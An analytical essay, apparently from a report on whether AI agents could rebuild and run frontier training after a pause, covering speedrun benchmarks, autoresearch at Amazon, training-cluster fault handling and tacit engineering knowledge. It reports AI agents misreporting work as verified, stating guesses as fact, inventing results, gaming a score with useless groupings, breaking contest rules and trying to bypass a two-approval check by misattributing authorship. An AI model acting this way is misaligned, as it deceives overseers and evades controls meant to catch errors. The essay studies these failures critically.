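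Agents set records with less human help in May 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents work for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the weight-update rule and related settings, so they cannot win by writing faster code. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the count to 2,930 steps, compared with the best human result of 2,990.

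The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but worse at deciding what to try. They sometimes tested a new method without first adjusting basic settings, such as the size of each update, and so dropped ideas that might have worked. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect then told them to use only new ideas, none beat the baseline. Much of their progress came from reading what human contestants had just published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness when they asked agents to invent a training method. The best result achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had recently designed.

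Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were only to check on progress, but some corrected an agent that had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. Claude often stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to continue, and once sat idle for two and a half hours until somebody told it to keep going. The interventions took little effort and few required much expertise, though noticing that an agent had spent too long on one method took more knowledge.

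Later agents did better at the same kind of task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results of 153 unaided runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The best human result was by then 2,600, so Fable 5 achieved about 82% of the reduction that humans had. It took more than eight days, and after the first day it had reduced the count only to 3,010.

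Agents can be cheaper than people at the start of such a task and more expensive later, because they run out of improvements they can find. By early 2026, each further 1% gain in speed on the main version of the contest took people very roughly 16 hours, or about $2,400 in labour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements to a record from March 2026, but with a budget above about $3,000, a person would have achieved more. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, spent heavily and found no real improvements, mistaking random variation for progress.

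METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, also uses the contest. Its pre-release checks of Claude Mythos 5.1 included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version with tighter limits (METR, 2026). METR (2026) called the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on a strong result in the speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

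An agent in a speedrun can verify within minutes whether a change helped, but the effects of choosing different data for a large model may take weeks to appear.

Most people restarting a pipeline would work alongside an agent rather than leave it to work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) tested this arrangement in a small pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had some AI help, so the pilot shows the benefit of a better model rather than the benefit of having one at all. The result suggests that the date of a pause would matter, because the two models came out only months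 apart, and people left with only the older one would have needed almost twice as long for this task.

Anthropic has also used its own test to measure how much newer models can speed up a small training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an average speedup of 69.61 times for Mythos 5, about a third more than for Mythos Preview two months earlier. Anthropic had to repeat the test after a hardware bug, since a hardware fault can change any score based on timing even if the code is the same.

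Mythos 5's speedup is about 17 times the fourfold speedup that Anthropic uses as its human reference point. This ratio does not measure how much more work the model did, because one good idea can double the speed of slow code in an hour, while the last few per cent can take days. The model far exceeded what a person achieves in one working day, but the result does not show how long a person would need to match it.

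### How small the test problems are

All of these tests use small models, mostly because experiments on large ones cost too much. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so ten hours on one chip comes to at most 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Prime Intellect's experiments in May used even less compute on average. Both figures are less than a hundredth of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave training runs unrestricted. The treaty's separate restrictions on research into better training methods might still cover something like the speedrun.

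Some gains at this scale disappear in larger models, while others grow. Small problems also have many published solutions, which a model may have learned from its training data. An agent could therefore do well on a textbook problem and still be unable to improve a frontier pipeline that experts had optimised for years.

OpenRSI, a project by researchers at several universities, plans a larger test in which agents try to improve the pretraining of models with up to 2.5 billion weights. Each attempt would take 18,432 H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 150 times less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Results at that size would be much better evidence about a restart than another speedrun record.

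### Working from a finished original

ForgeTrain's agent always had a working program to copy. Earlier attempts to have agents write whole systems show how much this helps. In one, agents wrote VibeTensor (He et al.) to do the job of PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. The agents had no reference to match, and their system ran between 1.7 and 6.2 times slower than PyTorch. Its individual parts worked but fitted together badly.

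Anthropic set sixteen Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents could check their work against a reference, the established compiler GCC, which made their compiler more correct. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the result could compile Linux, a very large program. But the compiler was incomplete because it still relied on GCC for the last stages of compiling, and Anthropic said it was not ready for everyday use.

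Hobbyists have taken this approach furthest. They rebuild the lost or secret source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. In 2026 AI agents began doing much of this work. By October, 404 Media reported, a website at the centre of the hobby was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot attributes the agents' success to their ability to check the result automatically against the original game. Rebuilt code that compiles to the same program is correct, even if nobody can explain every line.

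A finished original helps in three ways. It settles what the software should do, including in odd cases that nobody remembered to write down. It also lets an agent test each small piece separately and find errors at once, which matters because an agent that makes many mistakes can still succeed if it can find them with little effort. Finally, it reduces the need for an expert, because a person with no experience of training can see that two numbers differ but might not notice that a loss curve is falling a little too slowly.

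After a pause, agents would have an original pipeline to work from only if people had kept one. Megatron-LM and similar public software would almost certainly survive, so agents could use it as a reference for pretraining at the scales it already handles. A laboratory that kept its private pipeline would be better placed, especially if it also saved the internal values from a few training steps, as ForgeTrain's agent does. An agent could then rebuild a damaged or outdated part and check it against those values. An exact match might be impossible on new chips, which can round numbers differently, but the agent could still use the old values to locate serious errors.

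A retained model's weights are a poor substitute for its pipeline. An agent rebuilding a game's source code from the finished game can recompile part of it in seconds and compare the result with the original, but to check a rebuilt pipeline against the weights, a team would have to train the whole model again. Even a perfect copy of the pipeline would produce different weights if it read the data in a different order, so the team could compare only the two models' abilities. If the new model were worse, the team would not know from this comparison whether the cause was the data, the settings or a bug.

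A team training a model larger than any trained before the pause would have no original model to compare it with. The team could still test each part of the software against older code, and could train a series of smaller models to predict how the large one should behave. It would have to use those predictions as the reference and decide how far the real run could deviate from them before stopping it.

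## Running and debugging large training jobs

Once the code works, it has to run for weeks on thousands of chips. At every training step, each chip does its share of the calculation and then waits for the others, so one broken chip or cable can stop the whole job. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of them. Only three interruptions required significant work by engineers, and ordinary software handled the rest.

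The most expensive faults can leave the job running. A chip may return a wrong number without an error message, or a bug may make the model learn slightly less from each batch of data while the loss keeps falling. Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of training, nearly a tenth of SmolLM3's planned run, to a bug of this kind. After a pause, a team would need to notice that a run is going wrong as well as fix it, and agents are better at fixing problems than noticing them.

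### What Microsoft built around its code

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes how the company trained a model with about a trillion weights on roughly 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model uses 35 billion of its weights for any one token. Its main pretraining phase covered 30 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a run like it.

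Microsoft tests every machine before it joins a training job. Automated software stresses the chips, memory and connections for long periods, then sends traffic across the whole rack and sometimes between racks. Repaired machines must pass these tests again. During the job, monitoring software tracks signs of trouble such as heat and memory errors, and can take a suspect machine out of service. The job uses only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, which leaves some spare, and standby processes take over when something fails.

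Microsoft also gave up some speed to make training deterministic, meaning that two runs with the same hardware layout, software and settings produce identical weights. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and thousands of chips don't add in the same order every time by default. Microsoft therefore fixed the order of the sums and of the training data. After a restart, engineers can check that the repeated steps give the same loss as before. They also compare new versions of the code with "golden" reference configurations and have to explain any change in the numbers.

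The company measures the result as goodput:

goodput = ideal training time / actual training time

The main run was 90% productive, with 51 hours of overhead, which implies it took about three weeks. The chips spent 14 of the overhead hours making no progress and 6.5 repeating work after failures. The largest loss, 18 hours, came while the job ran more slowly than it should have. Microsoft treats this kind of slowdown as an incident even though nothing has crashed.

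Much of this would survive a pause, because it consists of software and tests that a laboratory can store and a retained model can read. It would still need work for a new design. When Microsoft changed its model's design and doubled the number of chips, utilisation fell from 22% to about 16%, and engineers had to write new optimisations to bring it back up to 20%. Microsoft also made a person or team responsible for each type of failure, and those people would be gone after a pause.

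### One fault, step by step

Suppose a run on 8,000 chips has gone well for ten days, and then the loss becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero). Training cannot usefully continue. The cause could be a chip that calculates wrongly, a recent code change, a strange batch of data, or settings that let the weights change too fast.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a sensible order for the tests. The system starts with monitoring that puts no load on the chips. If that doesn't identify the cause, the system suspends training and tests the machines more thoroughly. It can also retry the job in case the fault was temporary, return to an earlier version of the code, and replay part of the run to catch chips that make silent errors. ByteDance often prefers to remove a group of suspect machines rather than find the exact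 one, because thousands of healthy chips sit idle during the search.

The table applies this order to the NaN. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | What happens | Time to a result | Can an agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Monitoring software detects the NaN and stops the job | Seconds | Yes, and so can ordinary software |
| Candidate causes | Somebody reads the logs and lists recent changes | Minutes | Yes |
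| Cheap tests | Each machine runs a hardware check | Minutes to an hour | Yes |
| Replay | The job repeats the last steps on other machines, then with older code or without the suspect data | Up to several hours, using most of the chips | Yes, if it may use the chips |
| Fix | Remove a machine, undo a code change, skip some data or change the settings | Minutes to apply | Usually, except for changes to the settings |
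| Confirmation | Check that the run is healthy again | Minutes for a bad chip, days or weeks for settings | Only in part |

When training is deterministic, replaying the run on other machines is a good test of whether hardware caused the NaN. If the NaN disappears, the original hardware was probably at fault. If it returns at the same step, the hardware is probably fine and the agent can check the code, data and settings.

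A bad chip may corrupt the weights for days before anyone notices. A team can check any part of the run by replaying it between checkpoints and comparing the resulting weights with the saved ones. But replaying all of a ten-day run would take another ten days, so someone has to decide how far back to check.

A fix to the training settings is harder to confirm than a fix to the hardware, code or data. Suppose the NaN returns on healthy machines with the old code, and skipping the suspect data only delays it. An agent could restart with smaller weight updates, and the loss might fall smoothly within an hour, but that would not show that the fix was right. The instability could return a week later, and smaller updates can also slow learning, which may take days to show. Testing the fix on a small model may not be possible, because a small model may never reproduce the problem. The team could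 run both versions side by side, but that would take twice the chips or twice the time.

### AI diagnosis of real faults

Most of the faults that people report have ordinary causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines failures reported by users of open-source language models, including 431 crashes. Most of the crashes came from the user's software environment or configuration. There were only 19 hangs, 8 of them caused by problems in coordinating several chips. Reports like these understate silent faults, because people can report only what they notice.

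Some systems can handle a broken chip, from diagnosing the fault to restarting the job. In *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model searches thousands of error messages for the one that set off the others, then attributes the failure to either the hardware or the user's code. If it identifies a chip as the cause, the system can run a test to confirm this, isolate the machine and restart the job elsewhere from its last checkpoint. *SIGMA* (2025) uses three agents and treats a machine as suspect if its readings differ from the others, because healthy machines in a synchronised job have similar readings.

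Larger clusters still need people to diagnose faults. *ARGUS* (2026) describes monitoring software for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The software detects faults and suggests a cause, but relies on engineers to confirm it. In early trials, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

The best evidence on harder bugs comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports results on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. The researchers would score 100% only because the test excludes bugs they failed to solve or never found. OpenAI introduced the test with an earlier model, partly because some problems in an older test turned out to be impossible to solve under test conditions.

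OpenAI's researchers already rely on agents for this kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff say agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Fewer researchers come to the sessions where other teams help them fix experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If engineers get less practice at troubleshooting, some of this expertise may move from people to models before any pause begins.

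An agent can also name the right component for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in web services made of many small programs. Agents that found the faulty program often failed to work out how the fault had spread. Replacing a broken chip fixes a training job even if the diagnosis is incomplete in this way, but the right fix for an unstable loss depends on how the instability arose. A prototype designed to prevent the most common mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so some of the weakness was in the software around the models.

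Results from web services may not carry over to AI clusters. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and Yous (2026) deliberately caused faults in a system for running language models and found that established automated diagnosis methods did not work well on it. Data centres would still serve models during a pause, though, so their staff would keep dealing with broken chips and overloaded networks. They would get much less practice at keeping thousands of chips synchronised.

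### Twelve weeks of experiments at Amazon

Agents have also run long series of training experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems at Amazon. In the retrieval system, which finds similar books, an agent rewrote the whole training script for each experiment, and each run took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. In the grouping system, which sorts books into nested categories, an agent changed the settings and model design, and each run took 6 to 52 minutes on one chip. Each retrieval experiment cost about 760 times as much as a grouping experiment.

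The agents brought the retrieval system's best score to 1.82 times that of a version engineers had tuned for four weeks, though the average over several test dates was 1.63 times. They also roughly doubled the grouping system's main score. But they wasted many experiments in five recurring ways.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | In one series, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program ran out of time | A second model repairs expensive code before it runs | Caught 14 bugs in its first use |
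| Forgotten results | An agent tried 100 passes over the data at least six times, despite a written instruction not to | Notes that later jobs can read | Fewer repeats, but some continued |
| Exhausted ideas | Five experiments in a row made no real difference | Another model or a person suggests a new direction | Large gains followed some suggestions |
| Ignoring cost | An agent proposed a model that needed far more memory, without mentioning the cost | Check expensive jobs in advance and undo cheap ones afterwards | Agents still did not weigh cost against what they might learn |
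| Fixation on the score | An agent raised its score by splitting books into uselessly small groups | More measures, and human review between runs | Unsolved |

The agent continued through those 11 consecutive failures until a person intervened. On the grouping system, this wasted hours on one chip. On a job like Microsoft's, each wasted hour would use up about 8,000 chip-hours. Chandran and colleagues conclude that a team should prevent failures when experiments are expensive and undo them when experiments are cheap. A frontier run is among the most expensive experiments, so it needs advance checks chosen by someone who knows what to check.

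The agents sometimes went beyond their instructions. During an unrelated experiment, one noticed that the retrieval system covered only about 17% of the catalogue and, without being asked, wrote a method that covered the rest. It could spot the gap because its notes included statistics about the data, which is a good reason to give a retained model more information than its task seems to need.

These agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models would probably waste fewer experiments. The project did not run a controlled comparison to measure how much each remedy helped. Running many separate experiments is also easier in one respect than operating a single long run, because a failed experiment does not damage the next one.

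### Mistakes in everyday use

Anthropic examined a sample of 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 by its staff. It had Claude search the records for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, then group them by type.

In 41 uses, or 4.6%, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In one, it was monitoring a software release and reported that all was well, but it had searched for only one kind of error while 77,000 errors of another kind built up. An hour later, it still saw no reason to undo the release. Monitoring a training run is similar work. If an agent watched only the loss and wrongly called Microsoft's run healthy for a week, the company could lose a third of the run.

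Claude reported work as done or verified when it was not in 16 uses (1.8%). It told one user that a rebuilt reporting program was "verified end-to-end" although it had never run the program, which failed as soon as the user tried it. That mistake did very little harm. In a long training run, the untested program might be the one that reloads checkpoints. Nobody would discover the fault until a machine failed, and if the saved files were also unusable, the team would lose all progress since the last good checkpoint.

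In 9 uses (1.0%), Claude worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Claude tried to record the user as the author, which would have meant only one approval was needed, but a permission check stopped the attempt. In a training cluster, the blocks include the tests that keep bad machines out. An agent trying to restart a job quickly might bypass these tests and let in a chip that corrupts the weights for weeks.

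Smaller groups included four uses in which Claude ignored an instruction and three in which it invented details. In one of these three, it reported a security flaw based on a test it had never run. If it invented the cause of a training failure in the same way, a team could search in the wrong place while its chips sit idle.

A long run would involve many uses, so mistakes would be likely even at these low rates. If an unverified guess is equally likely in each use and independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 uses is 1 − (1 − 0.046)^50, or about 91%. Most of these mistakes would probably do no harm. The true rate could be higher, because Claude can count only the mistakes it recognises.

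Anthropic gives no comparable error rate for its employees, so the sample cannot show whether Claude is more careless than they are. People also miss silent faults, as Hugging Face's engineers and the NanoGPT contestants did. Anthropic says that even the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, remains well below its human researchers and engineers, but that judgment covers much more than error rates.

Some of Claude's mistakes are easy to catch without training expertise. While investigating the failed release, Claude blamed it for an alert that had gone off several minutes before the release began. The user doubted the explanation, and the times showed it was wrong. After a pause, a careful programmer could still ask for the evidence and check the times, but would find it harder to know which readings should have been on the monitoring screen.

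### Checking one model with another

A second model can remove some of these errors. At Amazon, three of the 14 bugs that the second model fixed were in the code for sharing work between chips. One of them would have made a job meant for eight chips run on a single chip for more than ten hours. Anthropic's sample also suggests this, since Claude could find its own mistakes when it reread the records to look for them.

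How the models divide the work matters as much as having an extra one. In Amazon's first version, a reviewer described problems for the original agent to fix. The reviewer's messages arrived in an unusable format 14 times in a row, and the original agent repeated one forbidden operation six times. Amazon replaced this reviewer with one that rewrote the code itself. An extra model can also add errors. A second copy of Claude produced the false explanation for the early alert, and the first copy passed it on without checking it.

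Models are less likely to catch errors that they share. None of Amazon's agents checked whether the score they were optimising was the right one, and it was human reviewers who noticed that the groups of books were useless. The second model at Amazon was more capable than the one it checked, so its success doesn't show that another copy of the same model would do as well. After a pause, a team could use retained models from several companies, which might share fewer errors, though they would still have learned from much of the same public writing about training.

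Running a test is better than asking another model to review the code, because a test can catch a bug that every model missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, of bugs that produce no error message. In one task, a pass over the training data finishes without processing any batches. The agent has to reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that exercises the repaired code. A hidden test then checks the fix, so a convincing explanation is not enough to pass.

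A laboratory expecting a pause could build a test like this from its own history by saving the logs of past faults, the explanations that turned out to be wrong and the actual causes. It could then see whether a retained model finds each cause from the logs alone. The test should include healthy runs that looked bad, since an agent that stops a good run also wastes chip time. OpenAI's 41 bugs are a start, but the most useful records would come from the largest runs, which are few and rarely described by the companies that run them.

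## Engineering judgment that was never written down

Companies rarely describe their largest training runs, so most of what their engineers learned from those runs is not stated in the text that models learn from. A retained model may still have some of this knowledge if it left traces in that text, because people can reveal a skill without describing it. For example, English speakers say "big red house" rather than "red big house", though few could state the rule. Language models follow it too, because the order appears in millions of sentences.

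Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in science, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Software can now recognise faces too, after learning from photographs, although nobody has managed to explain the skill. Machines may therefore be able to learn things that people know but cannot put into words.

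### Lasers that would not work

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new Canadian gas laser, the TEA laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the five North American ones that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or exchanged staff with it.

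In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one of the failures. The lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (a tendency to resist sudden changes in current). People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, but those who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

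Visitors could miss things too, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. Some thought the inductance of their transformer was insignificant until an experienced scientist from the Canadian laboratory saw that their success depended on it. Builders could also pass on needless difficulties. Collins estimates that one British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it could not machine its electrodes to the exact curves its source had recommended. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, and they worked perfectly well.

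Secrecy explains some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". AI companies have the same motive for secrecy, with far more money at stake. Collins (2001) later found that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

The lasers are a small case from the first years of a new technique, and Collins did not rule out that somebody could reinvent the device without help. By the time he wrote, one journal article had given scale drawings and part numbers. The rule about the short lead was tacit only until somebody noticed it and thought it worth saying. It is now in print, so a language model may have been trained on it.

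### Unsaid, bodily and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge has merely gone unsaid, because people kept it secret, did not realise that others needed it or had not noticed it themselves. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins thinks that collective knowledge lets people, unlike machines, adapt their actions to the social context.

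Taber reports that Collins counts laboratory craft knowledge as collective when it can be transferred only by moving staff. Knowledge about the laser lead fits that description badly, since one sentence could have conveyed it. Before a pause, a laboratory could write down this kind of unsaid knowledge if it knew what to include, but it could not write down knowledge that depends on a working community.

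Most training expertise mixes these kinds, but it can be roughly sorted.

| Part of training expertise | Main kind | Why it goes unwritten | What could teach it to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | Unsaid | Papers give the value that worked and leave out those that failed | Logs of failed trials, or new trials |
| Distrusting a loss curve that looks normal | Unsaid and bodily | Engineers recognise the shape before they can say what is wrong | Many curves, with a record of what happened next |
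| Handling chips, cables and cooling | Bodily | Technicians learn it with their hands | Very little that is in text |
| Knowing whom to ask | Collective | It depends on who is there and whom they trust | Staff messages, until those people leave |
| Deciding that a result is good enough | Collective | The standard moves with rivals, budgets and customers | Past decisions and the reactions to them |

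Physical skill matters less in AI training than it did for the machinists and explosives workers in nuclear weapons programmes, because most training work happens on a screen. When an engineer distrusts a training curve, the evidence is all in the numbers, even if the distrust feels like instinct. A model given enough curves can therefore learn to make the same judgment without the engineer's explanation.

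Knowing whom to ask becomes worthless when those people leave. After a ten-year pause, even a perfect record of who understood the networking code would lead a new team to someone who had retired or forgotten it. The team would need the knowledge that person once had, and would have to develop its own habits of asking and checking.

### What engineers leave behind

A model could infer some judgment from the code changes, discussions and logs that engineers produce as they work. Suppose the loss jumps during a run. Three engineers argue in an issue thread about whether to intervene, one of them halves the learning rate, and the log shows that the run recovered. A model that has read thousands of such episodes might learn a general rule about jumps in the loss, even though none of the engineers stated one.

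But an engineer who looks at a strange curve and rightly does nothing may leave no trace. Traces also rarely show what would have happened otherwise. A run that recovered after an engineer lowered the learning rate might have recovered anyway, in which case a model that learned to copy the change would be copying something that hadn't helped. Public traces come mainly from smaller projects, because the leading laboratories keep theirs private.

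Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *IdeaTaste* by asking how much of a research community's judgment models can get from its papers. They gave agents a library of work published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. They split each idea into its type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to matches that were rare among human papers.

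People are hard to predict too, since by this measure the 2026 papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of their content. The agents' proposals averaged 18% of that human level. The agents often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. Neither giving them more information about the field nor adding more agents did much to close the gap.

To check whether unusual proposals were better than what the community had tried, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The ones that matched no human paper did worst. Reading a community's papers was not enough for these models to learn what that community would try next. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might do better.

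Developers can also train models on judgments directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark, before anyone tests either. This works only where someone eventually finds out which idea was better. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes other attempts, including one that used institutional records, and says the field lacks clear signals for teaching or measuring this kind of judgment.

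### Practice with a score

Reinforcement learning can teach a skill that nobody has put into words, because the model learns from its scores. To teach a model when to distrust a training curve, for example, a developer could run thousands of small training jobs, hide faults in half of them and reward the model for stopping only the faulty ones. A new weapons designer gets similar practice over years, but a model can get it much faster.

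Training a model on scored attempts works best for tasks that take little compute to repeat and are easy to score. Nobody can afford thousands of frontier runs, and judgment learned on small runs may be wrong for large ones. For a standard that researchers share, such as whether a result is good enough to build on, the score has to come from a person or from another model's guess at what a person would say. The model being trained may then learn to get high scores without learning the standard.

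Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so a pause on training could restrict it. Much of the practice would have to happen beforehand. During the pause, a retained model with fixed weights could learn only from what it read as it worked, including its own notes.

The evidence on how well that works is mixed. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI let models including Claude Opus 4.8 keep notes while playing a complex board game, and the models had not improved after 30 attempts. Anthropic had more success on a task that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Claude Mythos 5 did better on nearly every measure when it could read eight scored reports of earlier attempts. But in those runs it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement.

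### Running the experiments again

A model can also find the answer by experiment, as the American laboratory did with its banister rail. Of the three routes, only this one can recover knowledge that left no trace. But it uses chip time, and somebody has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured that skill separately from coding. The model they were testing only described experiments and drew conclusions. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported back. The eight tasks covered work such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work in the same way, and compared each model with the best human attempt:

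compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score / model's chip time to reach the same score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's chip time. The uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is far above GPT-4's 0.03 in 2023. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Newer models mostly reach a good result sooner, while their final scores relative to the experts' have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

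These figures apply to tasks with a fast, accurate score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn gave two models a vaguer description and hid the score, and the models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had the score, so nobody knows how far their results would have fallen without it.

People still had an advantage in deciding which results to believe. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices). Experienced researchers teach students this kind of judgment, but it is also easy to write into an agent's instructions.

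None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. This may not show a serious limit in the models, since forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention.

Models have also become better at predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it, which is close to what weapons designers meant by a feel for what would work. They have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the last score will repeat and making the best prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. A model that predicted well could skip many experiments, which would help most when chips were scarce.

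Models seem worse at choosing which of their own ideas should get compute. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments in groups of five. The models predicted the results and ranked each group, and then another agent attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked experiment was better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one the model wrote down first.

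The result depends on the AI judges, which may have poor taste themselves. If they are right, the weakness hardly matters when each experiment takes 45 minutes on one chip, because a team can try all five, but it matters a great deal when the team can do only one large run. Experiments during a pause would also miss faults that appear only at full scale.

### Execution without judgment

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the speedup it got from Mythos 5 was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The company said AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, though it has published only some of the measurements behind this claim. METR tested the model before release and also saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Anthropic later found Claude Opus 5 about as good at AI research and development as Mythos 5, but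 still not close to replacing the company's research staff.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies that show this split in more detail. In the summer of 2026, the team took the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same question and could judge the agent's work closely.

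One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with data tables receives data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 of model use, credit for renting chips and access to the web.

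The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, said the agent made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals without success and concluding that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow and the data poorly chosen.

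The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame the technical problems themselves, except for one bug in the software around them that people had to fix. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

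The agents' first ideas were also good. Both reviewers said these ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, on weak evidence, with more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to build was impossible. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

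More criticism did not help the agents. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the whole approach.

Kirgis and colleagues think those AI reviews could offer a way forward. If a model can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. An AI reviewer that saw only the text scored papers from one of their agents about as high as the average human submission to another leading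 conference. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, the scores fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers by their agents was good enough for a top venue, and some contained invented results.

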